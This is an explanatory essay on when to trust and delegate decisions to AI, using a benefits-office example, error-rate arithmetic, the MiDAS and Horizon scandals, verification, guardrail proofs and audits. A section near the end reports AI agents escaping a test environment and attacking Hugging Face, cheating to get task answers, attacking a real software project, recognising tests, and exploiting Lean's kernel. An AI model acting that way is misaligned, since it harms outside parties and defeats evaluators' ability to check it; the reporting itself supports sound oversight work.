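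Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on four earlier answers. After one correct answer, the rule gives:

new estimate = 0.60 + (1 − 0.60) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.68

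Participants typically moved about half as far, which in this example would take them to 64%. They were slow to respond to both successes and failures, whereas algorithm aversion involves a sharp reaction to failure. The two findings are compatible because aversion is about how people treat a machine's errors compared with a human's, but together they show that people do not overreact to every error a machine makes.

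Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. With both factors in the analysis, each 10-point increase in perceived AI accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Someone who overestimates the AI and underestimates themselves will therefore delegate too much for two reasons.

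If the benefits office first used its system to summarise letters and it did so well, caseworkers might expect too much of its flags. They would probably lower their expectations only slowly, especially because the results of investigations take much longer to arrive than the answers in an experiment.

### What people want to hand over and what they want to keep

Trust is only one factor in what people are willing to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. For each of nine tasks, each from a different area of life, participants said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

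People were most willing to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 31.8% wanted the AI to do nothing. Across all tasks, 15.0% of answers favoured delegating the whole task and 16.0% favoured delegating none of it.

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more willingness to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People answered all the questions in one sitting, so these results are associations. Wanting to delegate a task may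 lead people to report more trust in the AI.

Someone who enjoys cooking can trust an AI completely to plan meals and still want to plan them themselves. A better AI would not change their mind, because they keep the task for enjoyment.

Many respondents wanted to delegate part of a task and keep the rest. One wanted an AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and consider it a common preference. In their coding, however, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. A much larger share, 66.2%, asked for some kind of help or collaboration, which does not necessarily mean wanting to check every result.

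The survey covered tasks that people would delegate on their own behalf. It does not show whether they would accept a public office delegating decisions about them, where the office would save time and they would bear the risk of mistakes.

### What people say and what they do

The respondents in that survey were unusually friendly to AI, with 61.9% reporting a positive attitude. By contrast, in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and most wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. General attitudes like these do not predict whether the same people will check an AI's work when they have a deadline.

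*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about delegating with what they did. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Beforehand, they rated how involved they usually stay in such work on a five-level scale. Two researchers then rated each session on the same scale. The 12 participants with less data science experience overestimated their involvement by about one level on average, and none underestimated it. The eight experts were roughly accurate.

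The data did not record who had left the company, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it.

In a study of 20 people from one company, those who began with more trust in delegating to AI finished more confident in what they had produced, but graders did not rate their work any higher. The study is too small to settle the matter, and the participants had rated their usual work, which may differ from this task.

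Researchers measure trust in several ways, which can give different results. Raees and Papangelis distinguish perceived trust, which people report in questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, which they show in their behaviour. To judge whether people's reliance is appropriate, researchers must also know which outputs were correct and, ideally, what the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance in this stricter way, and 20 of them used participants without expertise in the task. Since professional forecasters and lay people respond differently to advice, those results may not apply to experienced caseworkers.

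### Winning trust and deserving it

A supplier who wants the benefits office's caseworkers to use its flags more could let them adjust each score slightly or introduce the system on an easy task first. Both might well work, but the system would still flag 950 innocent applicants a year.

A real improvement, on the other hand, might not increase trust. If the supplier cut the number of wrong flags from 950 to 600 while still catching 400 cases, precision would rise from 29.6% to 40%. Caseworkers who had given up on the flags would not notice, and those who still used them would still find that most were wrong.

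People can learn to trust the better system when they soon find out whether its answers were right. In the in-person trivia tournament, players learned the correct answer soon after each question, and the order in which teams drafted their AI teammates closely followed the points those agents scored, with a correlation of 0.76. The caseworkers have to wait for an investigation to finish, and they never find out about the 100 cases that the system missed. Their trust is therefore weak evidence of how good the system is, and the office has to measure the system's performance directly.

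## How accurate and resilient a system must be

Of the 10,000 applications at the benefits office, the system correctly flags 400 and correctly leaves 8,550 alone. Its accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is therefore 8,950 out of 10,000, or 89.5%. But a system that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,500 innocent applicants, so it would be 95% accurate without finding a single case.

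### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally and depends heavily on the base rate. Only 5% of applications warrant an investigation, so a system that misses all of them loses only five percentage points of accuracy. Suppose the office's caseworkers, reading every application themselves, would wrongly flag 570 people and miss 200 cases.

| | Wrongly flagged | Missed cases | Accuracy |
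|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 950 | 100 | 89.5% |
| Caseworkers | 570 | 200 | 92.3% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 500 | 95.0% |

Flagging nobody has the highest accuracy and the system the lowest. By the number of missed cases, the order is exactly the reverse.

Other measures also mislead when people quote them alone. A supplier would probably advertise the system's 80% recall, while a critic would point out that 70% of its flags are wrong, and both would be correct.

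The same system's precision can change with how common true cases are. Because true cases are rare, a supplier might test the system on 500 applications that warrant an investigation and 500 that do not. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, it would raise 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. At the office, where true cases are much rarer, its precision is 29.6%. This is why NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says accuracy figures should come with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

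### A rule for delegating on performance

If performance is the only consideration, an office should delegate when the machine's expected loss plus its running cost is lower than that of the human alternative. The expected loss is the number of mistakes of each kind, multiplied by how bad each one is:

expected loss = (wrongful investigations × loss from each) + (missed cases × loss from each)

Suppose that every flag opens an investigation, a missed case costs $1,000, and the running costs are equal. If *w* is the loss from one wrongful investigation, the two totals are:

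- System: 950*w* + 100,000
- Caseworkers: 570*w* + 200,000

The system's mistakes cost less than the caseworkers' when 380*w* is less than $100,000, so *w*, the cost of each wrongful investigation, must be below about $263. At $100 per wrongful investigation, the system's mistakes cost $195,000 and the caseworkers' cost $257,000. At $500, the system's cost $575,000 and the caseworkers' cost $485,000.

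Further testing cannot settle the choice, because two officials can agree on every error rate and still disagree about how bad it is to investigate an innocent person. The harm includes a delayed payment, days spent collecting documents and the worry of being under suspicion. The applicant bears most of it, so little of it appears in the office's accounts, whereas the office pays for missed cases out of its own budget. An office that considers only its own finances will set *w* close to zero and choose the system.

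Running costs change the threshold. If the system saves $38,000 a year in staff time, it remains the better choice until *w* reaches about $363. The office keeps that saving, while applicants face the extra wrongful investigations.

By the same arithmetic, once *w* exceeds about $526, even the caseworkers' investigations do more harm than good, and the office would do best to investigate nobody. In reality the threshold would be higher, because more people would probably cheat if they knew nobody was checking.

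Under the rule, how accurate a system must be before decisions are delegated to it depends on the alternative it is compared with and the values applied. The rule also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, so a system could pass even if it made most of its mistakes against one group.

### Comparing the machine with the people who now decide

An office that required a fixed 90% accuracy would reject the benefits system and accept one that flags nobody. If it required no mistakes, it would reject every system and leave the decisions with caseworkers who miss 200 cases a year. It is more useful to compare a system with the people who would otherwise decide, given their actual training and workload. Offices often don't know how accurate those people are, because they measure a new system more carefully than they ever measured their staff.

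Breast screening has an unusually good comparison of this kind. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists spot possible cancers. It decided whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram, but no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

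The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening fails to detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results with their colleagues:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
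| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. AusDoc's headline reports the result as a 12% cut. AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, gets the direction wrong, although the article correctly describes the numbers as comparable. AuntMinnie also reports that the AI procedure reduced the reading work by 44%.

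The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that would have come to light after more than two years, or never, and patients gain less from having those found early.

Even so, the AI procedure meets the delegation rule more easily than the benefits system does. It did about as well or better on both kinds of mistake and took less work, so nobody has to weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer. The researchers made a value judgement when they set the 20% margin, because they had to decide how many more interval cancers would be tolerable. The result applies only to the arrangement they tested, so it doesn't support removing the remaining radiologist.

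### How performance decays in use

A test measures a system's performance under the test conditions. A robust system maintains its performance when conditions vary. Resilience also covers how a system behaves when it cannot do so. NIST expects a resilient system to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

Conditions often change because different people start to use a service. Suppose a recession brings the benefits office 10,000 additional applicants, none of whom warrants an investigation. If the false positive rate stays at 10%, the system wrongly flags 1,000 of them, and its precision falls from 29.6% to 17%. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 89.75%, so a manager watching only accuracy would miss the problem. The false positive rate may also rise. If many newcomers have irregular earnings, which resemble concealed income in the system's data, the system might wrongly flag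 20% of the newcomers, and precision would drop to 12%.

People also deliberately adapt to a system. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the system misjudges it. Data poisoning is tampering with the data the system learns from. Neither requires much technical skill at a benefits office. If 200 of the 500 applicants who warrant an investigation learn which details raise a flag and change them, the system will catch only 240 cases (80% of the other 300), and its recall will fall to 48%. The office would see fewer successful investigations and might conclude that fraud had fallen.

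A system fails more safely if it stops or passes the case to a person than if it carries on as usual. If a benefits office loses its connection to the tax records, the system could hold the affected applications for a caseworker, or it could treat every missing record as undeclared income and flag thousands of people overnight. Caseworkers also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time.

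The delegation rule has to include such failures, even if they are rare. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance each year that a faulty data feed makes the system flag half of all innocent applicants, or 4,750 people instead of 950. This adds an average of 190 wrongful investigations a year, for a total of 1,140, twice the caseworkers' 570. The system is then the better choice only if *w* is below about $175, rather than $263. Even $175 is too high, because an office facing 4,750 wrongful investigations at once would take much longer to clear each one.

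### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to process unemployment benefits. Until August 2015, MiDAS could accuse a person of fraud, find them guilty and collect the money without any human involvement. A federal judge set out the procedure in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, and remarked that the software was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules that the state's unemployment agency had written:

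1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days (14 on paper) had, by default, committed intentional fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant added that the mistake was unintentional.
3. It issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum.
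4. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds. Garnishment of their wages could follow.

Staff could do most of these steps themselves, and sometimes did. In one claimant's file, the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. The questionnaires had gone to an old address, and the state took nearly $6,000 from her. She acknowledged reporting her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake.

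The best-known figure about MiDAS, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), is that it was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from a partial review, in which the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review later covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and the state reversed about 70% of them. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

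All these percentages are shares of fraud findings that were wrong, so they concern precision. They do not measure how many frauds MiDAS missed or what share of honest claimants it accused. If the agency had handled a million claims in that time, 50,000 wrongful findings would have lowered the system's accuracy by only five percentage points.

The 44% error rate is the closest thing to a human comparison, and it reflects poorly on both people and software. It does not prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the rest. Investigators also may not have exercised independent judgement, since staff could decide cases by the same rules as the software, and a person who applies a bad rule by hand will reproduce most of its mistakes.

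The worst of those rules concerned intent. In most of the reversed cases, the state had overpaid people who had not meant to defraud it. MiDAS could detect a possible overpayment, but its programming could not establish whether a claimant had lied. Some of the discrepancies were also false. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. For example, if someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then loses their job, spreading that sum over all 13 weeks makes it appear that they earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

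MiDAS also lacked resilience. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, published in Government Technology, describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press which suggest that some data was lost or corrupted in the move from a 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS could not read certain scanned documents, so it accused some people whose paperwork would have cleared them. Judges hearing appeals were blaming the system by April 2014, but the agency let it keep deciding alone for more than another year.

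The design made each of these faults more harmful. When a reply was missing, MiDAS found against the claimant instead of passing the case to a person. One of the state's consultants had recommended that the system only propose decisions for an examiner to review. The same consultant had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

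In the terms of the delegation rule, the agency had a financial reason to underrate the harm, because a wrongful finding could appear in its accounts as a gain. One claimant faced a bill of $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Michigan Public reported that the penalties and interest in the agency's special fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

After the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, trained staff had to review every potential case. The agency confirmed this requirement in a legal settlement and agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state refunded $20.8 million and, according to AP's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases, to refund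 more than* (2017), dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. That was more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people had joined the case. In another case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs.

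The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a successor to MiDAS in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) and launched it on November 9, 2026. According to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026), state officials want the new system to handle routine procedures so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims. How well this protects claimants will depend on which claims count as routine, since under MiDAS an unanswered questionnaire counted as routine and was enough for a finding of fraud.

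## How a system's performance is verified

Verification establishes with evidence whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation establishes whether those requirements suit the intended use. Michigan's unemployment agency programmed its MiDAS software to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The software would have passed verification on this point, but the rule would have failed validation because people leave official letters unanswered for many reasons besides fraud.

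### What each kind of check covers

| Check | Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its stated requirements? | Tests, proofs, inspection of code and records | Whether the requirements are the right ones |
| Validation | Do the requirements suit the intended use? | Trials in real conditions | Whether conditions stay the same |
| Testing | How does the system behave on chosen cases? | Outputs compared with known answers | All other cases |
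| Formal proof | Does a property hold for every possible input? | A derivation that others can check step by step | Whether the property and the model fit the real world |
| Independent audit | Does an outsider confirm what the organisation says? | Data and records the auditor can obtain | Whatever lies outside the audit's scope |
| Certification | Does the system, or its management, meet a published standard? | An assessment on a given date | Later versions, and risks the standard omits |
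| Monitoring in use | Is the system still performing? | Results from live cases | Harm done before anyone notices |

Verification and validation are aims, and testing and proof are ways of achieving them. An audit or a certificate adds an outsider's assessment, and monitoring continues the checks once the system is in use. An office can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a supplier may hold a certificate for good record-keeping even though nobody has measured how many innocent people its system flags.

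Verification is necessary before delegating a decision when mistakes would do serious harm or fall on people who did not choose the system. Other decisions can be delegated without it. For example, someone who lets an untested app choose their music risks only a bad song, which they will notice immediately.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the supplier of the benefits system says that it attaches a document to the wrong applicant's file less than once in 1,000 applications. The office checks *n* applications chosen at random and finds no such mistake. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each application would have a 0.999 chance of being free of the mistake, and the whole sample would have a chance of 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the office needs a sample so large that a system this bad would pass no more than 5% of the time:

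0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The office therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000. The number of cases required is roughly three divided by the error rate, so showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases without a mistake, and showing a rate of one in a million requires about three million. If one mistake occurs, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700 cases.

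The calculation assumes that the cases come from the real population, that mistakes occur independently across cases, and that the system does not change. A supplier who updates the software every month may therefore never collect enough cases on one version.

Verification also requires someone to know the right answers, which is expensive at the benefits office. To estimate how many cases the system misses, caseworkers could investigate a random 300 of the 8,650 unflagged applications. They would probably find three or four that warranted investigation. If they found three, the best estimate would be about 87 missed cases, but the margin of error would run from about 20 to 250, so the system's recall could be anywhere from 62% to 95%. Nearly 300 innocent people would have been investigated to produce this estimate. A lighter review of their files would burden them less but would also miss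 more cases.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. The faulty data feed imagined earlier had a one in twenty chance each year of making the system flag half of all innocent applicants. All 10,000 applications pass through the same feed, so a year without trouble counts as only one clean trial of the feed. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in twenty, the office would need 59 years without such a failure.

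The office can do more by limiting the damage than by waiting for evidence that the failure won't happen. The system normally raises five or six flags per working day, and the faulty feed would push that to about twenty. If the system stops and alerts a caseworker when it reaches fifteen flags in a day, the office will catch the fault on the first day or soon after, whatever caused it. Staff can test that safeguard in an afternoon by giving the system bad data.

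### What a formal proof establishes

Testing examines cases one at a time, whereas a formal proof covers every case by reasoning from the program's code. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, that no single step can break, and that rules out the bad outcome. Suppose the office requires that the system never open an investigation when an applicant's tax record is missing. A proof would show that no investigation is open at the start and that the only instruction that can open one first confirms that the record is there. The requirement would then hold even for applications that nobody thought to test.

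Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why passing tests does not prove that a program has no exploitable flaw unless the tests cover every input. Such a claim is about all inputs (logicians call this form Π₁), whereas the claim that a theorem has a proof (Σ₁) can be established by finding one. They prove that a better search does not remove this difference. An AI trained on every known attack will find more flaws, but under any computable rule for when to stop searching, it will still report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

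The theorem rules out a universal method for telling safe programs from unsafe ones. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and Kang and Kim recommend that systems containing AI agents be designed so that such a proof exists before deployment. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. But *n* bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, and real machines have billions of bits.

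Even a correct proof of safety protects people only under four conditions. The program that checks the proof must accept only valid ones, and the mathematical theory behind the proof must be free of contradictions. The formal definition of "safe" must capture what people mean by the word. The model in the proof must also match the running system, and attackers will look for differences between the two.

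### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people accepting a machine's result because something else had checked it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim report that there were 719 manuscripts on 9 October. Many came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel goes through such a proof and rejects it if any step does not follow.

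A mathematician who relies on a proof assistant's kernel to check a model's proof does not have to trust the model. The mathematician does not need to know how the model found the proof, how often it is wrong or whether its earlier output was deceptive. If the proof is bad, the kernel rejects it, which wastes only some computing time.

Lean's kernel can also have faults. Its developers fixed one that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more that were found when AI systems attacked the kernel. An AI agent had used one of those three to make Lean accept a contradiction. These faults are much easier to deal with than faults in a large AI model, because the kernel is small enough for people to study and anyone can run the same proof through an independently written checker.

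Lean automatically verifies that a machine's proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to read that statement to validate that it matches what the mathematician had in mind.

### Decisions that have no such checker

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), the head of Axiomatic AI contrasts two pieces of news from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently, while systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outsiders during tests. He calls the gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry", and wants public, standardised testing tools to close it.

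Better tools will close only part of the gap. No calculation on an application form can show whether it warrants an investigation, because that depends on the applicant's bank account and living arrangements. Kang and Kim make this point about learning from data in general, where the right answer depends on facts about the world rather than on definitions, so no proof checker can confirm it. Sometimes the answer becomes known later, as when a biopsy settles whether a shadow was a tumour, but often it never does. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant will not find out how well that person would have done the job.

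Many decisions combine steps that a program can check with steps that it can't. Once a benefits office has established an applicant's income and household, the amount due follows from the rules, and a second program can recompute it for every case. No such check exists for whether the applicant reported their income truthfully. An office that separates these steps can automate the calculation, with strong evidence that it is correct, and have caseworkers establish the facts.

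### NIST's proof about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules and filters that should keep an AI system from handling forbidden requests. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of them withstands every adversarial prompt, meaning every input that someone has written to get past them. The proof is by one of its scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It runs as follows:

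1. Assume that the system accepts prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.
2. Pick a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are of length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that no program this short can print.
3. Suppose a checker could confirm this fact about some prompt. A program could then search all prompts and all proofs until the checker confirmed one, and print that prompt.
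4. The search program is short, since it needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount. For a large *n* it is shorter than *n*, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the fact, although it is true.

The theorem is narrower than the announcement. The checker cannot confirm the minimum length of a program that prints a given prompt, but this is separate from whether the prompt breaks the rules. A filter can block a prompt without this information, and a filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through. Concluding that some attack always succeeds requires a further argument that the proof does not contain.

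Vassilev adds a theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. A limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so someone could in principle check them all. His practical point still holds, because the limits are so high that no organisation could ever do it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) draws a more exact boundary. If a language model can produce any text, a filter can block everything a policy forbids and pass everything it permits if and only if some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. An algorithm can check text for banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide whether any given program would do harm when run, so any filter for harmful programs will make infinitely many mistakes. Amer and colleagues stress that this result does not show how often a filter errs in ordinary use, where errors may be rare. They advise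 lawmakers to set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary, instead of writing that "the system must never" do something. They also point out that a monitor able to see and stop every action can enforce some rules exactly. For example, the benefits office could guarantee that no letter leaves without a caseworker's approval, though not that an AI agent never writes an unfair one.

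The practical advice in NIST's announcement does not depend on the proof. NIST tells organisations to keep trying to find new attacks before others do, update their guardrails with each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Experience supports this approach. In slides from March, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Passing a security test is evidence about the attacks known on that day, so a decision to delegate based on it needs a date for the next review.

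### Test data that developers have not seen

A model trained on the test questions may recall the answers from its training data. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that guards against this by keeping its data private. Developers volunteer their models, and according to NIST (2026) the programme tests them in an isolated environment with common data, measures and scoring. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, which all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

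Withheld data makes scores more reliable and comparisons between models fairer, but it does not show how a model will perform at a particular office, whose applicants may be very different from those in the test set. NIST has also begun to address this problem with its draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). For the benefits office, results on a few thousand of its own past applications with known outcomes would be more useful than a high rank in a national comparison.

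### Systems that behave differently when tested

Any estimate of performance from a test sample relies on the system treating test cases like real ones. A program that scores forms cannot tell the two apart, but AI agents sometimes can, and some also aim for a good score instead of doing the task it is meant to measure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored them. Kang and Kim note that most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. A high score from such agents would have been weak evidence of their skill at the task.

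The UK AI Security Institute ran into a related difficulty when it replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test. Telling the model from the original incident that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, which complicates the second explanation.

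If a system can distinguish tests from real work, adding test cases does not show how it behaves in real work. Three thousand test cases without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system errs less than once per 1,000 cases it identifies as tests. Evidence about its behaviour in real work has to come from monitoring that work, using records the system cannot alter, with limits on what the system can do while the evidence is collected.

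### Audits in practice

With an independent audit, the public should not have to rely on an organisation's own claims about its system. New York City has tried to require such audits through Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

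The city's own checks were not much better. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Even a full set of reports would have covered only a narrow question. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but they need not show whether those people can do the job. The benefits system could pass a similar audit with seven in ten of its flags wrong. An audit is good evidence only about what the auditor had access to and was required to examine, and the organisation being audited should not decide that access or those requirements.

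### The Post Office and the Horizon system

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the subpostmaster who ran the branch as a thief. Faults in the software led to over 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. Many people went to prison for theft or false accounting. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

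English law once required verification in such cases. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that, under a 1984 act, the prosecution had to show that a computer was operating properly before it could use the records. Parliament replaced that rule just as Horizon was being introduced, and the old rule lapsed in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (2025). Courts have since presumed that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. The defendant has to find that evidence, usually in a system that someone else controls. The Post Office held Horizon's records and was also the prosecutor.

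How much the presumption contributed is in dispute. DIGIT reports that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. But the presumption can affect a trial even if nobody quotes it, because prosecutors who don't have to prove that a system worked can leave its fault records unexamined, and have a reason to do so.

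In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged, or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, courts would have had to satisfy themselves that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the government offered to act through court rules instead, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The bill became law in April without changing the presumption. On 1 May the committee that writes the rules approved a draft for consultation, and its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked.

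That worry is reasonable, since nearly every prosecution now involves a phone record or a database. But it is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's scheme, which would have required proof only where someone had reason to ask for it. Lord Arbuthnot said in the same debate that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence, and that their courts still function. Subpostmasters convicted on evidence from Capture, an even older system, are still trying to clear their names. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office is opposing the first of their appeals.

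AI makes the presumption that a computer was working correctly less useful, even when it is true. Police and prosecutors now use systems whose outputs are probabilities, such as software that identifies suspects from images, and *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that the law has not caught up with them. Horizon gave wrong figures because it was faulty, but the benefits system can work exactly as designed and still be wrong about 950 of the 1,350 people it flags. A court that presumed the benefits system was working correctly would therefore learn almost nothing about the applicant in front of it.

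## Whether trust requires an explanation

When a benefits system flags an applicant's file, the applicant will want to know why. A satisfactory explanation is one reason to trust a decision, and tests, proofs and audits are others. NIST therefore went too far when, in announcing a draft set of principles for explainable AI, it suggested that people would have no reason to trust an AI's decisions except a satisfactory explanation. A more careful version of the claim is that good results are never enough by themselves, and that nobody should delegate a serious decision to a system they cannot understand.

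### NIST's four principles

The final version, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sets out these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation.
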